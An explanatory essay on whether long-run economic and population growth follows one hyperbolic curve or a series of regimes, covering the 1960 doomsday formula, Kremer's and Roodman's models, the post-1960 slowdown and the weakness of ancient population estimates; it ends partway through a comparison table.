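# Hyperbolic growth in technological progress: one continuous curve or a series of breaks

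## What is hyperbolic growth, and how does it differ from exponential growth?

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. A bank deposit at fixed interest grows exponentially, so it takes as long to go from $100 to $200 as from $1 million to $2 million. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a date that can be calculated in advance. The idea matters to economic historians because population and economic output seem to have grown faster as they grew larger over thousands of years. It also figures in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence would continue an old acceleration or break with it.

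### The doomsday formula of 1960

The best-known hyperbola in the study of human history comes from *Doomsday*, a five-page paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a formula that fit them. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, with an interest in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

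Biologists of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that populations whose members can communicate might grow differently. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean better protection from hazards and a better living for each person. So they let the growth rate rise as a power of population and estimated the exponent from the data.

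It came out very close to one, which means that a population twice as large grows about twice as fast in percentage terms. As a function of time, their result is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left until the date at which the formula gives infinity. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026, with an error of 5.5 years either way. The typical gap between the curve and the 24 estimates was about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have placed doomsday within 300 years of the right date, and Napoleon within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun and found the first human being living some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

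The choice of 13 November was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the Friday arrived. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, growing at 0.83% a year. The formula gives roughly 480 billion for the same date.

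The formula had held up for a surprisingly long time, though. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that it was more accurate through the 1960s and 1970s than conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says it fell behind from about 1993. The two accounts barely conflict, since the actual population in 1994 was very close to the formula's figure of about 5.6 billion. The gap then widened quickly, and by 2020 the formula gave a population above 25 billion.

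The population's growth rate diverged from the formula well before its size did. In the formula, annual growth equals 0.99 divided by the years left until late 2026, which gives about 1.5% in 1960 and about 3% in 1994. Actual growth was faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and peaked at 2.1% in 1968 according to economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), or at 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). It then fell because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it was ending.

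How far this counts against the paper depends on its purpose. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, and recommends cutting the birth rate by about half, which is roughly what happened. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the work with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can change its own behaviour. Birchenall gives a less forgiving example, in which someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This is hard to reconcile with the story about Charlemagne, and it suggests that the fit succeeded partly because of where the data began.

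### The equation and its arithmetic

Exponential growth follows the rule

dy/dt = s·y

where y is the quantity, dy/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and s is a constant. Dividing by y shows that the percentage growth rate is always s. The doubling time is 0.693/s, so anything growing at a steady 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, however large it gets.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, requires interaction between the parts of a growing system. If two villages each grow exponentially at 2%, the two together also grow at 2%, even if nobody ever travels between them. In hyperbolic growth, the size of the whole affects how fast every part grows, so some process has to connect the parts, such as the copying of inventions.

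The general equation, in Roodman's notation, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

and the percentage growth rate is now s·y^B. The number B is the scale exponent. With B = 0 the equation turns back into the exponential one. With B = 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, and the 1960 population fit was almost exactly this case. With B = 0.55, doubling the size raises the growth rate by about 46%. That value is Roodman's preferred estimate for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, using figures back to 10,000 BCE. Its standard error is 0.05.

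The solution, starting from a value y₀ at time zero, is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

It looks forbidding, but the expression in the brackets is just y^(−B), and that shrinks by the same amount, s·B, every year. It is a straight line heading down to zero. When B is positive, y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite, and the line gets there at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

This date is called the finite-time singularity. No physical quantity can become infinite, so the formula will stop applying before then, but it doesn't show when.

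Superexponential growth is a broader term than hyperbolic growth, covering any growth whose percentage rate rises over time. Such growth does not always lead to a singularity. Roodman mentions a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow ever faster yet stay finite at every date.

Two simple rules follow from the solution. The first concerns doublings. Going from y to 2y takes a time of

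(1 − 2^(−B)) · y^(−B) / (s·B)

and to get the length of the next doubling one puts 2y in place of y, which multiplies the whole expression by 2^(−B). So each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last: half as long if B = 1, and about 68% as long if B = 0.55.

If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the infinite series adds up to 2,000 years. After ten doublings, the quantity is about a thousand times its starting size and less than two of the 2,000 years remain. The next ten doublings bring another thousandfold increase and finish with less than a day left. Nearly all the growth happens at the end, which is why a hyperbolic process can look almost static for most of its duration.

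The other rule gives the time remaining. Since the current growth rate g equals s·y^B, the singularity date simplifies to

time left = 1 / (B × g)

At 3.5% growth, a little below the world economy's average between 2000 and 2019, the singularity is about 29 years away (1/0.035) if B = 1 and about 52 years away if B = 0.55. Starting from the same growth rate, the economy's next doubling takes about 20 years under exponential growth, 16 or 17 with B = 0.55, and 14 with B = 1. These differences are small enough that a recession or a boom could hide them, so the values of B are hard to tell apart over a short period.

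The 52-year figure also differs from the forecast of Roodman's own model, whose median explosion date is 2047, only 28 years after his last data point. The model's speed is estimated from twelve thousand years of history, while the 52-year figure is calculated from today's growth rate. On a simple hyperbola with B = 0.55 and 28 years left before the explosion, output would be growing at about 6.5% a year, nearly twice the actual rate. Similarly, world population still matched the doomsday curve in 1994 even though its growth rate had already fallen below the curve's, so a good match in level is weak evidence that hyperbolic growth is continuing.

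### What the growth figures measure

Most people who argue about hyperbolic growth care about technology, which has no direct measure. They have to use a proxy, and which one they choose affects their conclusions.

Population has the longest record, and for most of history it was a reasonable proxy for technology because, as Roodman notes, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people but hardly made them richer. In the last century or so, population growth has slowed sharply while living standards have risen in much of the world, so the failure of the 1960 formula is little evidence about whether technology has slowed.

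Roodman chose GWP instead because he considered economic product a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. But until about 1800, his GWP series is mostly population expressed in dollars. It begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of what a person needs to subsist for a year. GWP is a flawed indicator of innovation in recent decades too, because it also rises when a poorer country such as China adopts methods that richer countries already have, which is real growth but not evidence of invention.

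Measuring output per person removes the direct effect of population size. In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820, so its growth looks exponential. But output per person is a poor guide to earlier technological progress. It barely rose over the thousands of years in which people learned to work iron, write and print, because population grew along with output.

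Productivity is the measure closest to the idea of technology. Economists usually mean total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. They calculate it as a remainder, so any mistake in counting workers or machines distorts it, and nobody has the necessary counts for the ancient world. For a long series on productivity at the frontier, Roodman uses output per person in France as a substitute. Productivity and total output can also diverge. In his model, research can yield diminishing gains in productivity while the economy as a whole still accelerates, because people, capital and technology all contribute to one another's growth.

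One person can call the record hyperbolic and another can call it exponential without either being wrong, because the first may be looking at world output since the invention of farming and the second at American income since 1820.

### One curve or several regimes

People who accept the same series can still read it in two ways. Roodman plots GWP on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase in output and each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold reduction in the years left before 2047. Hyperbolic growth forms a straight line on such a chart, and the GWP figures lie close to one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. On this reading, a single rule has linked the economy's growth rate to its size since the last ice age, and the revolutions are the effects of that rule seen over shorter periods.

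The economist Robin Hanson fitted the same kind of data in 2000 with a sum of exponential terms. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and a faster-growing term that starts near zero eventually dominates the total. This produces a short sequence of growth modes (hunting, then farming, then industry), in each of which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. If Roodman's straight line is the right description, AI could speed up the economy enormously without a sudden jump, whereas if Hanson's modes are right, an AI-driven rise in the growth rate would be the next break in the series.

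The word "break" can refer to several different events, and writers disagree about which of them count. A level jump is a sudden step in the quantity itself, as if world output doubled overnight and then kept growing at its old rate. A rate jump is a sudden step in the growth rate, so that output continues from the same level but grows faster. A change of law is a change in the rule that links the growth rate to size, with or without a visible jump. World population went through a change of law after the 1960s, when the total kept rising smoothly but the growth rate began to fall as the population grew.

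## Why would growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and why did it stop doing so?

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and extra output feeds more people. At least part of the slowdown occurred because this loop weakened over the last century and a half, as people stopped having more children when their incomes rose.

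### From people to ideas and back

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population grows to the limit of its food supply. Suppose the farmers in a valley can only just feed themselves, and one of them breeds a hardier wheat. Harvests rise and everyone eats better for a while. But more children survive, and the population grows until each person has as little as before.

Under Malthus's mechanism, growth speeds up only if a larger population improves its methods faster than a smaller one. If invention stops, the population stops growing, and if methods improve at a constant percentage rate, the population grows exponentially. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population would improve its methods faster because it contains more potential inventors.

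Large populations also get more out of ideas because ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A plough works one field at a time, but any number of farmers can copy its design. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the observation that the cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it. The benefit does, since a method that raises harvests by 1% yields ten times as much extra grain for ten million people as for one million.

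Two identical valleys using the same methods produce twice as much as one, so doubling the land, workers and tools doubles output. If the methods improve too, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In the equations below, technology multiplies the contribution of the other inputs, so doubling every input, including technology, quadruples output.

### Kremer's derivation

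Michael Kremer's model turns the loop into a few short equations. Output is

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land, and α is a number between zero and one. If α is two-thirds, twice as many people on the same land produce about 59% more food, because each of them works a smaller plot. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets T to one. Dividing by population then gives income per person:

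y = A / p^(1−α)

Population grows when income is above a subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. The simple version of the model assumes that this adjustment is instant, so income always equals ȳ, and

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

In percentage terms, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The remaining equation describes ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, then

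growth rate of A = c·p

where c is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous result gives

growth rate of p = c·p / (1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the scale exponent B is one. Von Foerster and colleagues had found almost the same value by fitting a curve, without an economic model. Total output here is population times ȳ, so it follows the same law.

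The exponent is exactly one only because of a convenient assumption, that a given number of inventors improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible rule, which Kremer generalises to

dA/dt = c · p^ψ · A^φ

Here the exponent ψ (psi) represents the effect of the number of people on research. It is above 1 if inventors help each other, as they may in cities, and below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) represents the effect of existing knowledge. If φ = 1, the equation reduces to the simple model. If φ is lower, each further 1% of progress takes more work than the last.

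Dividing the rule by A gives a growth rate for technology of c·p^ψ / A^(1−φ). In the Malthusian world A is proportional to p^(1−α), and substituting that in gives the general scale exponent:

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

So B is positive when the help from extra inventors outweighs the growing difficulty of discovery. Land's share of production, 1−α, multiplies that difficulty. When the share is small, a small technical advance supports many more people, and the extra inventors among them can make up for the harder problems.

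With ψ = 1, φ = 0 and a land share of one-third, B is two-thirds. In Kremer's version with capital, where land's share is only a tenth, B is 0.9. Both values are well within the range that produces hyperbolic growth.

A more pessimistic φ can change the answer. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 how much harder ideas have become to find in the modern United States, and Roodman translates their result into a φ of about −2.1. With this φ and ψ = 1, Kremer's formula gives B = 0.69 if land's share is a tenth. If land's share is a third, B is −0.03, which means practically exponential growth. Ben Garfinkel similarly reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. However, American research since 1930 may be a poor guide to how hard it was to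 improve earlier technologies such as the plough, and nobody has an equivalent estimate for the ancient world.

### Does a larger population really invent more?

One alternative is that knowledge accelerates by itself, with each discovery making the next one easier and population growing only as a result. In Jones's rule, this means setting ψ to zero. To produce B = 1 with a land share of one-third, φ would then have to be 4, and every doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without anything like that increase in its growth rate. φ could have been about 4 for most of history and dropped recently, but Kremer considers this less plausible than a theory in which research needs people.

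Comparisons between countries seem to fit the theory less well. Garfinkel notes that China had about 30 times Britain's population during the Industrial Revolution, yet historians usually say China made negligible technological progress then. Today many small countries are rich and many large ones are poor.

Part of the answer is that ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology from at least as many inventors. Belgium was richer because it had the skills and institutions to use what others had invented. The relevant population is therefore everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even after a very long delay.

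This does not explain why the inventions came from Britain rather than China. To explain that, Kremer lets research productivity depend on income and institutions. A larger population can then reduce invention by making people poorer, but if land's share of output is one-third, this happens only when each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Income hardly changed over thousands of years of subsistence, so this effect should not have interfered with the long-run trend.

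That seems a reasonable defence of the trend, but if institutions can outweigh a thirtyfold difference in population, then population is a weak guide to when and where an industrial revolution will happen.

Garfinkel also points out that if φ is even slightly below one, a large population with primitive technology should progress faster than an equally large population with advanced technology, because it still has the easy discoveries to make. The equation implies that a world of eight billion hunter-gatherers would soon be growing faster than ours. This strange implication can't be tested, but it suggests that the equation omits something important, such as schools, writing or the custom of doing research.

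### Why steady growth is the special case

Output increases other inputs besides population, because societies use part of it to build machines, teach skills and pay for research. Standard growth theory usually takes the growth of at least one input, such as the labour force or technology, from outside the model. Roodman instead makes every input depend on reinvestment, and shows that steady positive growth then requires the model's parameters to satisfy an exact equality.

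A simplified version of Roodman's example shows why. Let output equal A·X^0.9, where A is technology and X is machines, people and skills together. The remaining exponent of 0.1 applies to natural resources, which do not grow. If a constant fraction of output is invested in X, then X can grow at a steady percentage rate only if output grows at the same rate. But output's growth rate equals technology's growth rate plus 0.9 times that of X. Both conditions hold only if output grows ten times as fast as technology.

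Technology adds another condition for steady growth. If research gets harder as technology advances, keeping technology growing at a steady rate requires research spending to grow k times as fast as technology, for some k greater than one. Research spending is a constant fraction of output, so output also has to grow k times as fast. Steady growth is possible only if k is exactly ten.

Growth accelerates towards a singularity if k is below ten, because the economy outgrows the rising difficulty of research, and fades away if k is above ten. Nothing in the model moves k towards ten, so a long period of steady growth would be a remarkable coincidence.

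The instability can also lead to decline, because machines wear out and people die. Roodman ran two simulations that were identical except that every input other than population started at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded. In the second, wear and tear outpaced reinvestment and the economy never took off.

Hyperbolic growth is compatible with the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Adapted to this model, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that k is about 4, so each doubling of technology makes the next 1% of progress 16 times as expensive. But in the example, each doubling of technology eventually brings ten doublings of output, roughly a thousandfold increase. Society can then afford enough additional research to outweigh the higher expense, so progress still accelerates.

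The multiple of ten depends on population responding to output, as machines do. In Roodman's example, machines, people and skills each have an exponent of 0.3. If population instead follows its own path, the inputs that still respond to output have a combined exponent of 0.6 rather than 0.9, and 1% more technology raises output by about 2.5% rather than 10%. With k = 4, that is too little to sustain acceleration, so growth settles at a rate that depends on population growth.

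With less severe diminishing returns, machines, skills and technology would be enough to keep growth accelerating without the link to population. Roodman's illustrative parameters imply such a case, with k = 1.5, which is below 2.5. Whether losing the link to population ends hyperbolic growth therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, and the modern estimates suggest that it gets harder quickly enough for hyperbolic growth to end.

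### Why people stopped having more children

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to hold income at subsistence. This cannot last, because population growth has an upper limit, whereas technology's growth rate rises with population and has no limit in the model. With a land share of one-third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at that level. If population can grow by at most 3% a year, incomes will rise and keep rising once technology grows by just over 1% a year.

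In Kremer's fuller model, population growth also rises with income among the poor but falls with income among the rich. As wages rise, time spent looking after children costs more in lost earnings, particularly for women whose pay has risen. Technology also makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Once average income passes a turning point, further growth lowers fertility. The model therefore produces the fall in fertility seen in the demographic transition (the shift from high to low birth and death rates) without any famine or environmental collapse.

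Fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman worldwide in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations estimates that Roodman cites. World population growth peaked in the 1960s even though food and income per person kept rising, the reverse of what Malthus would have expected.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* gives the UN's central projection, a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much earlier, in 2056. They think world fertility is already too low to maintain the population, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

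The link broke earlier in the richest countries, in about 1880 according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). Output per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards and has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1900. The later date of 1960 applies to the world as a whole, where billions of people in poorer countries had yet to go through the same change.

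### The cancelled singularity

The best-known popular account of the slowdown is Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). Alexander, who credits most of the post's good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, plotted how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped falling around 1960.

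The chart exaggerates the turn somewhat. Its horizontal axis shows the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the fifty years from 1960 to 2010 take up as much room as the three centuries from 1660 to 1960. A later reference date would squeeze the recent points together and make the flattening less noticeable. But the end of the acceleration is not just an artefact of the chart. Alexander notes that the pattern looks similar when the horizontal axis shows the size of the economy, which does not depend on a reference date.

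In Alexander's explanation, the Industrial Revolution changed how people used the gains from growth without interrupting the old trend in total output. Before it, extra output supported a larger population at subsistence income. Afterwards, more and more of it went into machines and higher incomes. Tractors can replace farmhands but cannot invent anything, so growth no longer produced new inventors at the old rate.

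This explains why total output stopped accelerating, since population growth is one component of output growth, but it is less convincing about productivity. Population has grown from about 3 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion. In Kremer's simple model, where technology's growth rate is proportional to population, technological progress should therefore be more than two and a half times as fast now as it was then. Kremer notes that with φ = 1, technology would continue to speed up after fertility began to fall, because population would still be growing.

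Alexander mentions two complications: most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier, and the easiest discoveries come first. The earlier levelling off does not explain why growth stopped speeding up, because a growing share of people in those countries became researchers. The increasing difficulty of discoveries must therefore explain most of it.

### Why growth became steady

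Jones's rule shows how more researchers can produce steady growth instead of acceleration. Let R be the number of researchers, and for simplicity set ψ to one. Technology's growth rate is then c·R / A^(1−φ). For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of technology = growth rate of R / (1−φ)

Growth therefore stays constant while the research workforce keeps expanding, but slows if the workforce stays the same size. Bloom and colleagues' results imply a φ of −2.1, so the number of researchers would have to grow by about 4% a year to sustain technological progress of 1.3%. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research drives growth but population growth limits it in the long run.

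Jones's model fits the broad facts well. Davidson observes that over about 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of output per person stayed constant. The model also implies a gloomier forecast than Alexander's. He expected a stable population to mean a stable growth rate, but in Jones's model growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising. Countries can delay that point by moving more people into research, but the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible, though he also thinks explosive growth is possible.

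Jones's model explains how steady growth is possible, but Roodman is not satisfied that it explains why American growth has been steady for so long. Population growth is the most natural source of a constant growth rate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person barely changed. A rising share of researchers can make up for the decline, but it has to rise at about the right pace for two centuries, which looks like luck. Roodman suggests that the steady growth may be a temporary departure from the accelerating trend, or a stage on the way to slower growth.

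World growth in 2026 shows no sign of returning to the old curve. On 4 December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projected 3.1% for the year. The October edition gave the same figure, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

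If growth had followed the simple hyperbola that ends in 2047, it would now be nearly 9%. War and expensive oil have slowed growth this year, but they explain little of a gap that large. With population growing at 0.83%, the OECD figure implies that output per person is growing at about 2.4%, and some of that comes from poorer countries catching up.

### Land, crops and the role of invention

Even if the equations are right, invention may have had little to do with growth before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel thinks Kremer's model overstates the role of invention. Farming societies also grew by clearing new land, spreading crops and animals to new places, and accumulating draught animals and other capital.

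Garfinkel's main example is China between about 200 and 1800. Much of its growth seems to have come from an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later from American crops that could grow on land unsuited to rice or wheat. Farmers also turned marshes into paddies and terraced hillsides, while wider markets and changes in property rights led to better use of resources. Improvements in machines and working methods seem to have mattered much less.

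The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2003) takes a similar view of the world before the Industrial Revolution in general. He argues that societies produced many important inventions, but that these were not a major factor in economic growth, and that better institutions and expanding trade were more important.

Roodman has replied to Garfinkel that economists use "technology" for anything that raises the output from given inputs, including institutions and culture. More people may mean more societies trying different arrangements, and others can copy those that succeed. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way ideas do. That doubt seems fair, since a state can lose good courts or secure property rights much more easily than a population can forget how to plough. The broad definition also makes Kremer's theory harder to refute, because almost any source of growth can count as technology.

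Land clearance fits less easily under that heading, but it is simple to add to Kremer's model. If the amount of farmland can change, then

growth rate of p = growth rate of T + (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

Suppose that clearing land adds a constant 0.05% a year, and that ideas add an amount proportional to population, equal to 0.5% a year at a billion people. With 5 million people, ideas would add only 0.0025%, a twentieth of the contribution from land. The two contributions would be equal at 100 million people, which the world reached around 500 BCE according to the estimates Kremer uses. Growth would look almost exponential for thousands of years before the acceleration became visible.

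Land clearance could have driven most early growth even if the feedback loop is real. In that case, early population figures would be very weak evidence about the loop, and a curve fitted to the whole period would mix two different processes. Land clearance alone cannot explain the later acceleration unless the area of cleared land grew at an ever higher percentage rate, and the supply of land eventually runs out.

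The spread of crops is a more awkward case. Maize reached China after 1500, but people in the Americas had domesticated it thousands of years earlier. Its spread illustrates nonrivalry, since Chinese farmers could plant maize without leaving less for Mexican farmers. But the timing depended on ships crossing the Atlantic and had little to do with the number of potential inventors alive in the sixteenth century. Garfinkel accepts that the voyages could also count as products of technological progress, but leans towards treating the exchange of crops as a fluke.

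Such evidence weakens the claim that Kremer's loop explains the growth rate in any particular century. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the loop matters over ten thousand years, because even borrowed crops and better-run markets began as someone's idea. How much the loop contributed before 1800 depends on whether growth was already accelerating by then.

### Is the slowdown a break in the curve?

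Growth stopped accelerating without a level jump or an obvious rate jump. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B = 0.55, that doubling should have raised the growth rate by about 46%, but growth is now slightly below its average for those years. World output has therefore gone through a change of law, as population did, from a positive scale exponent to one near zero.

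In Kremer's fuller model, the same equations produce accelerating population growth at first and falling population growth once incomes pass the turning point. Kremer finds a single pair of values, φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, that fits both eras. In the Malthusian era they give a scale exponent of one, and in the modern era they imply that population growth of 1% a year produces steady technological progress of 2% a year. On this view, the economy has followed one law all along, and the hyperbola was a good approximation to it while people were poor.

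On this account, the underlying mechanism may well be continuous, but growth still departed from the curve that Roodman and von Foerster fitted to the past. If the hyperbola depended on extra income producing more people, there is no reason to extend it into a period when extra income produces fewer.

Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, also counts the slowdown as evidence against it. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he says decades of flat growth would be unlikely under continuous acceleration but ordinary under a series of exponential modes, although he thinks Hanson's version of the modes also has trouble with the recent stagnation. He still expects acceleration to resume eventually. In the models here, that would require either that research become much easier or that output could buy a new input capable of inventing things. Alexander and Davidson both suggest AI as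 that input.

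## How good is the evidence that growth accelerated steadily before 1800?

Growth was certainly faster in the eighteenth century than in 10,000 BCE, but the evidence for a steady rise in between is weak. Most of it is world population estimates that researchers have borrowed from one another for decades. England has better records, and productivity there seems to have stayed flat from 1250 until about 1600 and then started to grow.

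### Where the numbers come from

No one counted the world's population in ancient times, so every long series relies heavily on guesswork. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviews two alternatives, inferring past populations from mutations in living people or from the quantity of bones, tools and pots in the ground. He concludes that neither can yet produce a reliable series for the whole world. At best, a compiler adds up specialists' figures for each region and adjusts them for known events.

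Most of the figures in this debate come from Edward Deevey's 1960 *Scientific American* article and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones from then until 1900, and mainly United Nations figures after that. For dates since 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones could add up regional estimates that drew on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today, and that they joked about having occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky".

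Later population datasets are less independent than they look because they reuse earlier estimates. The economist Angus Maddison, whose income estimates are the standard source for the last two centuries, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population before 1500. HYDE is a database that maps land use and population since 10,000 BCE. The version described in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) took its population figures before 1950 largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Livi-Bacci's early figures come from Jean-Noël Biraben, who collated published numbers for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it backwards. Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023* (2024) uses a newer version of HYDE.

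The figures for world output require more inference than those for population. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied Kremer's population series by income per person, but Maddison's estimates of world income began only in 1820. De Long found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. Any error in population growth therefore affects his output series twice, once through population and once through income per person.

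His preferred series also includes a fourfold increase in output per person since 1800, to allow for goods that did not exist before. He calls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. World output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it.

Hanson (2000) fitted his growth modes to De Long's preferred series, changing only the population estimates before 10,000 BCE. The arguments for separate modes and for a single curve therefore depend on many of the same guesses. De Long found that nearly all the published population series were close to each other, but warned that this did not make them correct.

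### How large the errors could be

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put world population in 10,000 BCE at 4.4 million, plus or minus about 100%, which gives a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. The true figure can't have been near the bottom of that range, since people already lived on every continent except Antarctica. Even for 1700, their estimate of the world's cropland has a margin of error of 25% either way.

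The population estimate for 1 CE matters most here because that date separates early farming from the centuries before industry. McEvedy and Jones give 170 million. Other series that Kremer reproduces give 133 million (Deevey), 256 million for 14 CE (Colin Clark) and 300 million (the middle of John Durand's range). Durand's figure is about 75% higher than McEvedy and Jones's.

The estimates differ far more for 4000 BCE, when Kremer's main series has 7 million people and Deevey's has 86.5 million. The two series also show almost opposite patterns in when early farming populations grew. In Kremer's, population grows 24-fold between 4000 BCE and 1 CE. In Deevey's, it grows sixteenfold in the four thousand years before 4000 BCE, and then only by about half up to 1 CE.

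Some figures were also calculated from assumed growth rates, so any acceleration a researcher finds in them may only reflect those assumptions. Durand graded Clark's estimates from A to D, and Newberry reports that most got a D, the grade for estimates based on an assumed growth rate instead of evidence about the place and time.

Kremer considered this danger and argued that it worked against his theory. McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off, which is not what he proposed. His defence is reasonable, but it also makes jumps and plateaus in their series poor evidence against his theory, because the compilers may have put them there.

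### Kremer's regression

Kremer tested his theory by comparing the population at the start of each of 37 periods, from one million BCE to 1990, with the average growth rate during the period. Each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate 0.524 percentage points higher (standard error 0.026). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. When he let the scale exponent B vary, his estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960.

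Kremer got similar results from other population series, with coefficients of 0.522 for Deevey's data, 0.497 for Clark's and 0.816 for Durand's. He took this as a sign that measurement error did not produce the finding. But Deevey's series differs from the main one by a factor of twelve in 4000 BCE and still gives almost the same coefficient, which suggests that the ancient figures have very little influence on the result.

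The table compares the main series with the fitted line. Its last column shows how long each increase would have taken if growth had always been 0.524% a year per billion people.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | Actual length (years) | Length on the fitted line (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.058% | 4,000 | 34,000 |
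| 1000–200 BCE | 50 to 150 | 0.137% | 800 | 2,500 |
| 200 BCE–1400 CE | 150 to 350 | 0.053% | 1,600 | 730 |
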